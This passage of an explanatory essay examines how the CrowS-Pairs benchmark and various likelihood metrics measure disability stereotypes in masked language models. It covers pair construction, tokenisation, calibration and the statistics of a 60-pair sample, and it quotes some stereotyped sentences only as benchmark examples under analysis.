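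The slur's effect on the score depends on which words the metric counts. The slur is probably rare in BERT's training text, so a metric that includes the slur's own probability would penalize the offensive sentence and lower the score. RoBERTa also learned from web pages shared on Reddit, where slurs are likely to be more common, so its penalty should be smaller, and it could look more biased than BERT on this pair because of word frequency. The CrowS-Pairs score, which Nangia and colleagues published with the dataset, counts only the words that the two sentences share, and the direction of the slur's effect on that score is unclear.

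### The group that text seldom names

People without disabilities are an unmarked group, meaning that writers seldom name them because readers take them as the default. A reporter may mention that a witness uses a wheelchair, but won't mention that another witness walks. Blodgett and colleagues found that 11 of the 100 sampled pairs named an unmarked group, as in "young straight man", which is much less usual than "young gay man".

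This problem is hard to avoid in pairs about disability. The partner of "People with schizophrenia are so stupid" is "People without schizophrenia are so stupid", and hardly anyone writes about "people without schizophrenia" except in medical research. A metric that scores the words that name the group will tend to give the unusual phrase a lower score. The model then appears to prefer the stereotyped sentence, which raises its bias score. The effect reverses in pairs that violate a stereotype, because the sentence about the advantaged group then counts as more stereotyped. Only about 15% of all CrowS-Pairs items are of this kind, so the unusual phrasing should usually raise the bias score.

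The direction of the error is less certain with the CrowS-Pairs score. Its formula ignores "with" and "without", but the odd phrase can still make the rest of the sentence harder to predict, which would again raise the score. However, both sentences contain "schizophrenia", so if the model's predictions barely change between "with" and "without", the two sentences get almost the same number and tiny differences decide the result. The score then moves towards 50, and a real stereotype could go undetected.

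Blodgett and colleagues see no easy solution, because comparing a disadvantaged group with a dominant one requires sentences that name both, and people don't usually write that way.

### What the revisions changed

Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*, repaired some of these faults while translating the dataset into French, and revised the English sentences too. They found 22 pairs with an unnecessary difference in wording, 64 in which a second change altered the meaning, and 64 in which the two groups belonged to different categories, such as "poor" and "white", where they replaced "white" with "rich". The revised English file in the paper's repository has 1,467 pairs and leaves out 41 that were untranslatable or too specific to American culture.

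Névéol and colleagues report that the repairs made little difference to the English models' overall scores, but they don't print the comparison. On an extended English set, BERT scored 61.5 on disability and RoBERTa 69.2, close to their original scores of 61.7 and 71.7. The extended set also includes a few disability stereotypes collected in France, so these differences can't be attributed to the repairs alone. Software versions also affect the scores. When Névéol and colleagues reran RoBERTa on the original sentences with newer versions of the code, its overall score was 65.4 instead of 64.1.

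The faults may still matter. The three kinds of repair affected at most 150 pairs, or 10% of the dataset, whereas Blodgett and colleagues found some fault in 97% of their sample. Replacing "white" with a better comparison group doesn't help with the problem of unmarked groups and may make it worse. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel out in the overall score while individual pairs remain misleading.

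The French translation also shows how fixing a pair can change the belief it tests. One English pair says that a man made himself look crazy because he was "mentally ill" or "sane". A direct translation needed phrases of different lengths, so the translators used the French for "psychologically fragile" and "psychologically solid". The sentences now match in length, but the pair tests a belief about psychological fragility, which isn't the same as mental illness.

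### Rating the sentences and asking disabled people

A benchmark could also give less weight to pairs whose sentences hardly differ in how stereotyped they are. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (Liu, 2024) measures this by showing annotators four sentences at a time and having them pick the most and least stereotyped. From 8,799 sets, Liu calculated scores between −1 and 1 for 2,976 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. For example, "Most Muslims are violent" scored 0.44, and a sentence about a woman who wants to become a doctor scored −0.33. The scores from two annotators had a correlation of 0.90.

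None of the rated sentences came from the disability category. Liu trained BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on the ratings and used them to score all of CrowS-Pairs. On average, the models scored the sentences about disabled people as more stereotyped than the sentences they were paired with. Liu acknowledges that the predictions are less reliable for categories without human ratings. They may also be circular, because the benchmark is supposed to test these same kinds of model. In a separate set of hateful comments, all three models scored those about disability as the least stereotyped of six categories, but this may only be because their training lacked disability examples. Human ratings wouldn't take long to collect. At Liu's rate, the 120 sentences in the disability pairs would need about 355 sets of four.

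The choice of raters also matters. Blodgett and colleagues recommend involving people with lived experience of harmful language, and suggest that crowdworkers may be too removed from a benchmark's purpose to write good items. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants from seven disability groups, including people with mental health conditions, autism and hearing impairments, read a short story related to their own group and rated how far they agreed that each sentence was ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. The study also used prompts to pick out the ableist words, explain the problem and rewrite the sentence. A benchmark's writers could use the same steps to check that a pair expresses a belief that disabled people encounter.

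Respondents to the survey in *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) give separate ratings for how toxic and how ableist a comment is, then explain their answers. One comment, "Life is not worth living if you can't walk", contains no slur but expresses a very negative belief. Having both ratings would help separate a sentence like this from one that is merely abusive. Neither study produced sentence pairs for masked language models, so their methods still need adapting.

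### One pair rewritten

The pair about mentally ill people who love to torture people draws on the stereotype that mentally ill people are dangerous, and it is a good candidate for repair. Replacing "White" with "Mentally healthy" gives a relevant comparison, but "mentally healthy people" is an unusual phrase, and "love to torture people" is a strange thing to say about anyone.

A better version is "People with schizophrenia are violent" and "People with diabetes are violent", which names a condition in both sentences and states the belief plainly. Only one word changes, both sentences are grammatical, and neither is true by definition. The model might still favour one condition regardless of the rest of the sentence. A researcher can check for this by adding a control pair with a trait unrelated to the stereotype, such as "People with schizophrenia are left-handed" and the same sentence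 about diabetes. The first pair is evidence of a stereotype only if the model's preference for schizophrenia is stronger with "violent" than with "left-handed".

The pair still has two weaknesses. Articles that argue against the stereotype also put "schizophrenia" near "violent", so a model could learn the association partly from text that rejects it. And because diabetes is a chronic illness, the pair compares mental with physical illness, so it can't show how a model treats disabled people compared with nondisabled people. For that comparison, a benchmark still has to mention nondisabled people explicitly, which writers usually don't do.

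## Scoring a sentence pair by likelihood

Even a well-built pair, such as the rewritten one about schizophrenia and diabetes, can give a misleading result if the metric is unsuitable. Metrics differ in which words they score and in which words the model is given when it predicts them. Either choice can hide a stereotype the model has learned or suggest one it hasn't.

### Hiding one word at a time

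Most of these metrics build on the pseudo-log-likelihood. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, used it to choose among candidate sentences from speech recognition and translation systems. They made one copy of a sentence for each of its tokens and hid a different token in each copy. The model then assigned a probability to each hidden token, and they added up the logarithms:

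PLL(S) = Σ log P(w | S without w), summed over every token w in the sentence S

The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and a probability of 0.001 becomes −6.91. A score closer to zero means the model assigned the words higher probabilities.

A phrase's pseudo-log-likelihood can be far from the logarithm of its true probability, as "Down syndrome" shows. A left-to-right model predicts "Down" using only the words before it. If it gives "Down" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "syndrome" 0.9, the phrase contributes −9.32. A masked language model uses each word to help predict the other. If it gives both words 0.9, the phrase contributes only −0.21, however rare it is. The pseudo-log-likelihood therefore measures how well the words fit together more than how likely anyone is to write them.

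Salazar and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it helps separate fluent sentences from merely common ones. On pairs of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences, BERT and RoBERTa beat the left-to-right model GPT-2 by up to 3.9 percentage points. These tests show that the method can be used to identify good English, but not that it can be used to identify stereotypes.

### From the StereoSet score to AULA

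The tokens in a sentence pair fall into two sets: those that both sentences share, U, and those that differ, M. In CrowS-Pairs, M is normally the group term. In StereoSet, it is usually a trait, as in "The male is strong" and "The male is weak". Nadeem and colleagues measured how well a model could predict the differing tokens from the shared ones. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, write their formula like this:

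StereoSet score(S) = (1/|M|) × Σ log P(w | U), summed over every token w in M

|M| is the number of differing tokens. Dividing by it gives an average, so a word made of two tokens doesn't get a lower score just because it is longer.

This formula scores only the words that differ, but common words tend to get higher probabilities whatever the sentence is about. Nangia and colleagues point out that a model may give "John" a higher probability than "Shaniqua" because it has seen "John" more often. Kaneko and Bollegala counted group words from CrowS-Pairs in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books, and ranked eight frequent ones in each category. For disability, "normal", "smart" and "healthy" came first, ahead of "ill", "mentally" and "autistic". The difference in average rank between advantaged and disadvantaged words was as large for disability as for nationality, and larger than for the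 other seven categories. The comparison is crude, with only eight words per category, but it suggests that scoring the group term often favours the sentence about people without disabilities, which lowers the bias score. Unusual names for the group without a disability, such as "people without schizophrenia", have the opposite effect.

Nangia and colleagues avoided scoring the group term by predicting the shared words from it instead:

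CrowS-Pairs score(S) = Σ log P(w | U without w, M), summed over every token w in U

The group term is never hidden, so its own probability isn't part of the sum. Nangia and colleagues also tried hiding random sets of tokens, or all of them at once. They kept the formula that most reliably scored sensible sentences above nonsensical ones, though they describe this check as informal. They acknowledge that a model may have learned too little about a rare group term for it to affect the other words. It can help if the term is spelled like more common ones, as "Laquisha" is like "Lakeisha". A model might also learn something about "quadriplegic" from "paraplegic", but "aphasic" has no common related words.

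Kaneko and Bollegala object to hiding words at all. Hiding a word removes information that the model could have used, and BERT correctly predicted only 63% of the shared tokens in CrowS-Pairs this way. They argue that probabilities from such inaccurate predictions are a poor basis for measuring bias. The visible context also changes each time a different word is hidden. Their All Unmasked Likelihood, or AUL, gives the model the whole sentence and scores every token:

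AUL(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ log P(w | S), summed over every token w in S

|S| is the number of tokens in the sentence. A model could in theory copy every visible word with complete certainty, but its internal representation loses some information. BERT recovered 83% of the tokens in CrowS-Pairs and RoBERTa recovered 99.5%. When Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words, these figures fell to 70% and 81%, so the models weren't simply copying. This shows that the predictions depend on word order, but not that the small differences between two sentences reflect stereotypes.

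AUL also brings the group term back into the sum, so the term's frequency can affect the result. The effect is probably smaller than in the StereoSet score, because the model's input includes the word it has to predict.

The last formula, AULA, adds a weight for each token:

AULA(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ α(w) log P(w | S), summed over every token w in S

The weight α(w) is the average attention on the token, meaning how heavily the model draws on that token when combining information from across the sentence. Kaneko and Bollegala added these weights so that articles and prepositions would count for less than more meaningful words. The weights help detect stereotypes only if the model's attention is high on the words that express them.

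In one of Kaneko and Bollegala's examples, the metrics disagree about two sentences that differ only in whether immigrants or Americans are said to be good only at jobs with little human contact. For BERT, the CrowS-Pairs score is −33.84 for immigrants and −31.72 for Americans, so the less stereotyped sentence scores higher. AULA favors the stereotyped sentence, with −0.01 for immigrants and −0.03 for Americans. Kaneko and Bollegala consider AULA correct and attribute the other result to "Americans" being about twice as common as "immigrants" in their corpus. But the CrowS-Pairs score doesn't include the probability of either word, so frequency could only matter indirectly, through each word's effect on the predictions around it. There is also no independent evidence of which sentence BERT should prefer.

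Kaneko and Bollegala claim more broadly that hiding words understates bias against disadvantaged groups, but their direct evidence comes from a baseline that hides the whole sentence at once, whereas the CrowS-Pairs score hides one word at a time. Zalkikar and Chandra defend hiding words because masked language models learn by filling in blanks. Both researchers want their measurements to include any bias that appears in a blank. Their metrics, based on CRR and ΔP, compare each hidden word with the model's top guess.

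The older formulas are still in use. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package, offers both the CrowS-Pairs score and AUL, and *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) uses the original CrowS-Pairs score.

### The argument over calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the words to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, cite earlier work suggesting that poor calibration may distort pseudo-likelihood scores. They therefore score CrowS-Pairs in much the same way as StereoSet. For the pair about trailer parks and mansions, they compare the probabilities of the words that differ. If a group term has several tokens, they hide one at a time and average the probabilities.

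This is a sensible remedy when each group term is a single token. Both terms are then scored at the same blank in the same sentence, so making all the model's probabilities there more or less extreme doesn't change which term is more likely. When scores are summed over several blanks, however, correcting the probabilities could change which sentence has the higher total if the model is overconfident about some blanks but not others.

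Meade and colleagues don't show how often this happens in CrowS-Pairs or which way it shifts the score. Poor calibration could raise or lower the score for any group. The remedy Meade and colleagues propose also brings back the word-frequency problem that Nangia and colleagues designed their formula to avoid.

### A worked pair

The example compares the sentences "Blind people are helpless in the kitchen" and "Sighted people are helpless in the kitchen". The pair and the log probabilities in the table are invented, and the example treats each word as one token. The CrowS-Pairs score leaves "Blind" and "Sighted" visible and hides each of the other tokens in turn.

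| Hidden token | After "Blind" | After "Sighted" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | −1.90 | −0.60 | −1.30 |
| are | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| helpless | −6.20 | −7.10 | +0.90 |
| in | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| the | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| kitchen | −4.10 | −4.00 | −0.10 |
| full stop | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | **−13.75** | **−13.15** | **−0.60** |

The model gives the stereotyped word, "helpless", about two and a half times as much probability in the sentence about blind people. But it gives "people" a probability of 55% after "Sighted" and only 15% after "Blind". A real model could easily show such a difference, because writers use "blind" before many nouns, including "men", "children" and "mice", while "sighted" mostly appears in comparisons with blind people. The difference for "people" outweighs the one for "helpless", so the sentence about sighted people scores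 higher and the pair is counted as a preference against the stereotype.

The same effect can inflate a score. In a pair about "autistic people" and "normal people", "normal" is used with far more nouns than "autistic" is. The word "people" may then be easier to predict after "autistic", and the pair could count as stereotyped even if the trait word makes no difference. This problem also affects pairs about other groups, because every group term appears more often with some words than with others. Whether it raises or lowers the score depends on the two terms in each pair.

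The StereoSet score would probably favor the stereotyped sentence in the worked example. Suppose the model assigns "Blind" a log probability of −6.0 in the blank before "people are helpless in the kitchen", and assigns "Sighted" −10.5. Most of that difference could reflect how rarely people write "sighted" rather than a stereotype. A control pair, like the earlier one about left-handed people, would help show how much of it does.

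### A weak signal among neutral words

Even if neutral words don't favour either group on average, they add noise, which obscures the stereotyped word's effect more in longer sentences. Suppose the stereotyped word in every pair adds 0.9 in favour of the stereotyped sentence, as "helpless" does above, and each neutral word adds a random difference drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4. The model would then prefer the stereotyped sentence in about 87% of pairs with four neutral words, but only about 71% with 16, although its association with the stereotype is equally strong.

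Some evidence suggests that words other than the stereotype strongly affect real scores. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* took pairs such as "Women are really weak" and "Men are really weak", then made control pairs by replacing the trait with its opposite, such as "strong". If the stereotype determined the CrowS-Pairs score, changing the trait should have changed RoBERTa's preference between women and men. Instead, the scores for the original and control pairs were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.87 across four sets of English sentences. The correlation was highest when the control pairs only negated the stereotype, which may partly reflect how badly models of this size handle negation.

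The study also tried scoring only the trait word. On one of the English sets, this reduced the correlation between original and control pairs from 0.52 to 0.14, so the result depended much more on the trait. On a smaller Slovak set, the correlation stayed just below 0.8. Scoring only the trait word helps in some cases, but it requires sentences in which a single word carries the stereotype, and many CrowS-Pairs sentences have no such word. These tests all concerned gender, so the size of the effect for disability is unknown.

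Dilution affects every group. Like the muddled pairs described earlier, random noise from neutral words pulls scores towards 50, so by itself it can't make an unbiased model look biased. An unbiased model can look biased if the neutral words consistently favour one group, as "people" does in the example with "normal".

### Synonyms that don't count

Each blank in a benchmark has one accepted word. If a model predicts "dependent" for blind people, the score doesn't count that stereotype when the test sentence says "helpless". Kaneko and Bollegala give an example from StereoSet, "The chess player was ___", where many words could fill the blank. Across StereoSet, BERT's top prediction matched one of the two test words only 2.2% of the time.

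The probabilities for a blank add up to 1, so a synonym the model prefers can take enough probability from the scored word to even reverse the result. Suppose that after "Blind people are", a model gives 8% to "dependent", 4% to "vulnerable" and 0.1% to "helpless". After "Sighted people are", it gives these words 1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. The three words get 12.1% for blind people and 1.9% for sighted people, which is a strong stereotype. But a metric that scores only "helpless" would give the opposite result, because that word is twice as likely for sighted people.

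Conversely, if "helpless" has more competing synonyms in the sentence about sighted people, it may look like a stereotype about blind people even though the total probability of such words is the same in both sentences. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* argues that a proper test would add up the probabilities of all the stereotyped, neutral and anti-stereotyped words that could fill the blank. Metrics that compare the true word with the model's top guess have the same problem because they still depend on one exact word.

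Synonyms compete for probability whatever the group, and Kauf and Ivanova (2023) warn about this for likelihood scores in general in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. It further complicates disability comparisons when the metric scores the group term, because "Deaf", "hard of hearing" and "hearing-impaired" share the probability that a model might otherwise give to one term. This would lower the score of the sentence about deaf people, but the comparison group can also have several names, such as "able-bodied", "non-disabled" and "healthy", so the overall effect depends on the pair.

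### The size of the preference

The bias score only counts pairs, so it can hide a difference in how strongly the model prefers each kind of sentence. *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (Liu, 2024) gives a made-up example with four pairs. The model prefers the stereotyped sentence in two pairs, by an average of 0.7, and the other sentence in the other two, by 0.1. The bias score is 50, even though the preferences for the stereotyped sentences are seven times as strong.

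Real models show a milder version of this imbalance. Using AUL on CrowS-Pairs, Liu found that BERT's average margin was 0.113 when it preferred the stereotyped sentence and 0.093 when it preferred the other one. The margins were 0.054 and 0.043 for RoBERTa, and 0.052 and 0.046 for ALBERT. Nangia and colleagues, who calculated confidence from the ratio of the two sentence scores, also found that all three models were typically more confident when they chose the stereotyped sentence. On CrowS-Pairs as a whole, the percentage therefore leaves out some evidence of bias.

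These results don't show whether the same is true of the disability pairs. The calculation isn't specific to disability, and it can also overstate bias. A model that slightly preferred the stereotyped sentence in 40 pairs and strongly preferred the other sentence in 20 would score 66.7, even though its average preference could go against the stereotypes. With only 60 pairs, each near-tie can move the disability score by 1.7 points.

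*Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) reports the average difference between the two sentence scores alongside the percentage. This helps because the average accounts for the size of each preference, but a few badly built pairs with very large differences can dominate it.

Liu proposes a measure that fits one bell curve to the scores of all the stereotyped sentences and another to the scores of the less stereotyped ones. It compares the two curves in both directions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. The final score is the larger divergence as a percentage of the sum of the two. In Liu's tests, this measure ranked three models in the same order even on random samples of 30% of CrowS-Pairs, while the CrowS-Pairs score and AUL sometimes changed the order.

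The measure can miss bias even though its rankings are consistent. If the two curves are equally wide, the two divergences are equal no matter how far apart the averages are. The measure then gives 50, its value for no bias, even if the model prefers the stereotyped sentence in every pair. Because the formula uses the larger divergence, the result also can't fall below 50, so it can't show a preference against stereotypes.

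### Terms that split into several tokens

Many rare words consist of several tokens. Kauf and Ivanova use the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". The original pseudo-log-likelihood masks one token at a time. Each token is easy to predict from the other two, so the word gets a high score even when the model would give it a low probability based on the rest of the sentence.

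Suppose a model splits "quadriplegic" into four pieces and gives each one a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three. The word then contributes only −0.42 to the score. A more common word that forms a single token, such as "athletic", might contribute −7 in the same position, so the rare word would look far more probable.

To correct this, Kauf and Ivanova hide each piece along with all later pieces of the same word, so the model has to predict the start of "quadriplegic" from the rest of the sentence. If that first piece scores −9 and the other three are still easy to predict, the whole word scores about −9.3, lower than "athletic". In their tests, the corrected scores tracked word frequency more closely and agreed better with GPT-2's. On a large set of sentence pairs that test grammar, the correction raised accuracy only from 84.2% to 84.7% for BERT base and from 85.4% to 86.7% for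 RoBERTa base.

If a metric scores the group term by masking one token at a time, a disability term split into several tokens can get an inflated probability. This makes the stereotyped sentence look more likely and raises the bias score. The method Meade and colleagues use has this weakness.

Phrases have the same problem. In the CrowS-Pairs examples that contrast "mentally ill" with "white", "mentally" is a strong clue to "ill" and "ill" is a fairly strong clue to "mentally", while "white" has no companion word that makes it easier to predict. Kauf and Ivanova's correction doesn't solve this because it only hides pieces of the same word. "Down syndrome", "wheelchair user" and "hard of hearing" could cause similar problems.

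The CrowS-Pairs score avoids this inflation because it leaves out the group term. It can still miss a stereotype if a shared trait word splits into several pieces. If a model can complete "childlike" from its visible half, the group named in the sentence hardly affects the prediction. The two sentences then score nearly the same, and small differences in other words decide the result. The effect of splitting on AUL is harder to predict. AUL averages over every visible piece, so extra pieces in a group term can raise or lower the score.

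Splitting can affect any group with a rare name, but it is probably a bigger problem for disability than for gender, because many disability terms are long medical words and the most common gender terms are short. The amount of splitting also varies by model. In the three English text collections that Kauf and Ivanova examined, BERT split between 8% and 20% of words, while RoBERTa split between 24% and 40%.

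The correction may not remove every effect of splitting. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) used it to test five multilingual models on English sentences about groups in the Indian state of Goa. Models that split the group names into more pieces tended to have lower bias scores (r = −0.821), but with only five models, this correlation isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The models also differ in how much Indian text they were trained on, which could explain both the splitting and the low scores. If the link is real, it suggests that models learn weaker associations with names they represent badly. A similar effect could lower the scores for rare disability terms, but nobody seems to have tested this.

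### Whether 50 means unbiased

Nangia and colleagues call 50 the ideal score, and *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* still treats it as the score of a model without stereotypes. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* disagrees, noting that we would probably call a person biased if they preferred a stereotyped sentence half the time. If the choice is between an insult and a neutral statement, such as "All women are people", the ideal score might be 0. It also questions whether a model that is hostile to women half the time and to men the other half should count as unbiased.

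The standard of 50 makes more sense for CrowS-Pairs, where both sentences should make the same claim about different groups. A model that treats blind and sighted people equally should not consistently favour either sentence. But the standard only tests for equal treatment, so a model can meet it while associating both groups with insulting claims. It also assumes that nothing else makes one sentence more likely. By the earlier estimate for faulty disability pairs, a model without stereotypes could score about 63 by giving higher likelihood to the sentences that make more sense.

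Whether a score understates bias depends on the baseline, which is the score an unbiased model would get. Suppose an unbiased model would score 42 on a set of disability pairs because of rare group terms and ordinary neighbouring words. A score of 55 would look only slightly biased, but it would be 13 points above the baseline. If the unbiased model would score 63 instead, the same 55 would suggest a preference against the stereotypes. Control pairs can help estimate this baseline, but CrowS-Pairs doesn't include any.

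In *Social Bias Probing*, Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues (2024) reject both the 50% threshold and the comparison of only two groups. They combine each stereotype with many identities from the same category, including disability, to make about 1.5 million test sentences. For each sentence, they calculate perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a left-to-right model to predict. They divide this by the perplexity of the identity term alone, so that a rare term doesn't make its sentence look unlikely. Their bias score is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio across identities, averaged over the stereotypes.

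A model that treated every identity the same would have a variance of zero, so researchers don't need to treat 50 as neutral. But the variance would be equally high whether the model associated a stereotype most or least with disabled people. To tell these cases apart, researchers also have to look at which identities have the lowest ratios, and those ratios can still depend on how naturally each term fits the sentence.

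A score near 50 can also mean that a model can't process the language of the test. Barbosa and colleagues tested their five models on sentences in Konkani, the official language of Goa, and the bias scores ranged from 49.2 to 53.4. They then checked how often each model gave a higher likelihood to a meaningful sentence than to a meaningless one. The multilingual version of BERT did so only 43.5% of the time, so its bias score of 50.5 doesn't measure its stereotypes. IndicBERT-v2, a model trained on Indian languages including Konkani, favored the meaningful sentence 91.4% of the time but had a bias score of 49.2. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that it can process Konkani but has little information about Goan groups.

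BERT and RoBERTa handle English much better than that, but they may still have learned little about some disabilities. If the word "aphasic" was rare in a model's training data, the model may have learned no stereotype about aphasic people, or it may not connect the word with what it has learned about people who have trouble speaking. Either case could produce a score near 50. Adding a meaningless sentence to each pair would show whether the model can handle the sentence, but not whether it has learned what the disability term means. Testing that would require a factual control, such as checking whether the model gives "speaking" a higher probability than "walking" in a sentence about what aphasic people find difficult.

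## Working out what sixty pairs can show

Even with sound pairs and a good metric, a disability score would still depend on which pairs the crowdworkers happened to write. The scores that Nangia and colleagues published in 2020 describe the 60 disability pairs exactly, but most readers take them as evidence about disability stereotypes in general, and 60 pairs are a small sample for that.

### An interval for each score

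A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. Here, the true rate is the percentage of pairs on which the model would make the stereotyped choice if the same kind of workers kept writing pairs in the same way indefinitely.

BERT's interval contains every possible true rate that is consistent with its score on 60 pairs. If the true rate were 50%, scores on different sets of 60 pairs would have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, using the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) with p = 0.5 and n = 60. About 95% of those scores would fall within 1.96 standard deviations, or 12.7 points, of 50%. BERT's score is 11.7 points away, so 50% belongs in the interval. A rate of 45% doesn't, because BERT's score is 16.7 points away and the limit there is 12.6. Repeating this test for every possible rate gives an interval from 49.0% to 72.9%.

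This range is called the Wilson interval, and a formula gives both ends directly:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed share (37/60 for BERT), n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96.

| Model | Stereotyped choices | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 37 of 60 | 61.7 | 49.0–72.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43 of 60 | 71.7 | 59.2–81.5 |
| ALBERT | 49 of 60 | 81.7 | 70.1–89.4 |

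The more familiar textbook interval uses the standard deviation at the observed score and extends equally far in both directions. For BERT it gives 49.4 to 74.0, which is almost the same, but it is less reliable for small samples. If a model chose the stereotyped sentence in all 60 pairs, the textbook interval would have zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true rates and found that with 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well in these simulations, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends them for a single yes-or-no score based on 15 to 100 items.

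Both kinds of interval assume that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful here. For example, a model may respond in the same way to all seven pairs that contrast "mentally ill" with "white". At the extreme, if all seven are disability pairs and always give the same result, the 60 pairs are only as informative as about 35 independent ones. BERT's interval would then run from about 45 to 76. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests widening the error bars when questions come in related groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction is also unreliable for small tests.

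The interval also doesn't include variation between training runs. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained the base version of BERT five times with the same settings but different random seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the training text. The disability scores averaged 69.0, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The BERT that Nangia and colleagues tested scored 61.7, almost two standard deviations lower, although its overall score of 60.5 was above the retrained models' average of 57.1. BERT's modest disability score may therefore be partly due to chance in one training run. All five retrained models were scored on the same 60 pairs, so averaging their scores doesn't make up for the shortage of sentences.

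### Disability as the highest category

RoBERTa and ALBERT both scored highest on disability in one of the most common tests, as the earlier comparison with their overall scores showed. That would be surprising if common tests generally understated disability bias. Disability also had the highest average for the retrained BERT models, though only by 0.1 points for the base version. For the large version, disability averaged 79.0 and religion 72.2.

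A recent left-to-right model shows the same pattern. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 1B on a revised CrowS-Pairs with 65 disability pairs. At the end of its main training phase, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 49 of them (75.4%), again the highest rate of any category.

These results make a general underestimate less plausible, but they don't rule it out. Even the highest-scoring category can be understated, although ALBERT's score could rise by at most 18.3 points. The rankings are also less certain than they look, because small categories' scores vary more by chance, which makes those categories more likely to rank at the top or bottom. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of another model, each trained with a different seed. Scores for physical appearance, which has 72 pairs, spanned 19.4 points, while overall scores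 spanned only 3.9.

The models are also tested on many of the same faulty pairs. These pairs could raise all their disability scores together, so agreement between models is weak evidence.

### Testing a score against 50

A significance test calculates how often a model with no preference would get a result at least as far from 50 as the one observed. For such a model, each pair is like a coin toss, so the exact probabilities come from counting the possible outcomes of 60 tosses. The probability of 37 or more is 4.6%. The usual two-sided test also counts results equally far in the other direction (23 or fewer), which gives a p-value of 9.2%. This is above the conventional limit of 5%, so BERT's result is not statistically significant.

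A model needs at least 39 stereotyped choices, or a score of 65.0, to reach significance. The p-value is 5.2% with 38 such choices and 2.7% with 39. It is about 0.1% for RoBERTa, which made 43, and less than one in a million for ALBERT, which made 49. BERT's score would be significant in a one-sided test, which counts only results in the stereotyped direction. But that test is appropriate only if the researcher chose it before seeing the score and had no interest in a preference against stereotypes.

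Nangia and colleagues didn't run such tests, and both Blodgett and colleagues and *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* criticize them for this. Nangia and colleagues write that all three models "substantially favor" stereotypes in every category. The evidence doesn't support this claim for BERT on disability or age. On age, BERT chose the stereotyped sentence in 48 of 87 pairs (p = 0.39).

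The test also assumes that an unbiased model would score 50, but the earlier estimate for faulty pairs suggests it would score about 63. ALBERT's interval lies entirely above 63, while RoBERTa's includes it. If that estimate is right, only ALBERT's score is clear evidence of disability stereotypes.

### How often sixty pairs miss a real bias

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. If a model's true rate of stereotyped choices is 60%, it will make 39 or more such choices in only 26% of sets of 60 pairs, so the test would miss the bias about three times out of four. If the true rate is 70%, the power rises to 84%.

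Researchers often aim for at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That takes about 200 pairs if the true rate is 60%, and about 780 if it is 55%. The 241 pairs that would match disabled people's share of the world's population would therefore be enough for a rate of 60% but not 55%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend doing this calculation before an experiment, for a range of plausible true rates. They advise against doing it afterwards with the observed score as the true rate.

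A small sample makes the score noisier but doesn't lower its expected value. If the true rate is 60%, the average score over many sets of pairs is 60, whether each set has 60 pairs or 6,000. With 60 pairs, individual scores are more scattered, and about 7% of sets would give a score of 50 or less.

People can easily underestimate bias by reading "no significant bias" as "no bias", even though BERT's interval includes rates as high as 72.9%. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* reports a non-significant result for gender on the original CrowS-Pairs sentences (p = 0.28), but states that its negative results don't prove that models are free of gender bias.

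This misreading affects disability more than the larger categories. BERT scored 58.1 on race and 61.7 on disability, but only the race score is significant (p = 0.0003), because it is based on 516 pairs. A summary that listed only significant biases would include race and leave out disability, even though the measured preference was stronger for disability.

Small samples can also exaggerate bias if researchers report only significant results. When the true rate is 60%, the sets of 60 pairs that reach significance have an average score of about 68. If researchers published only those results, the average published score would be 18 points above neutral instead of 10. Card and colleagues warn that this happens whenever researchers select results from underpowered studies by significance. Small samples can therefore make disability bias look smaller or larger than it is, depending on how researchers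 interpret and report the results.

### Comparing two metrics on the same sentences

Suppose metric A counts 37 of the 60 pairs as stereotyped and metric B counts 45. Their intervals, 49.0–72.9% and 62.8–84.2%, overlap, but this doesn't show that the difference is due to chance, because both metrics scored the same model on the same pairs. An unusually easy or hard set of pairs would affect both.

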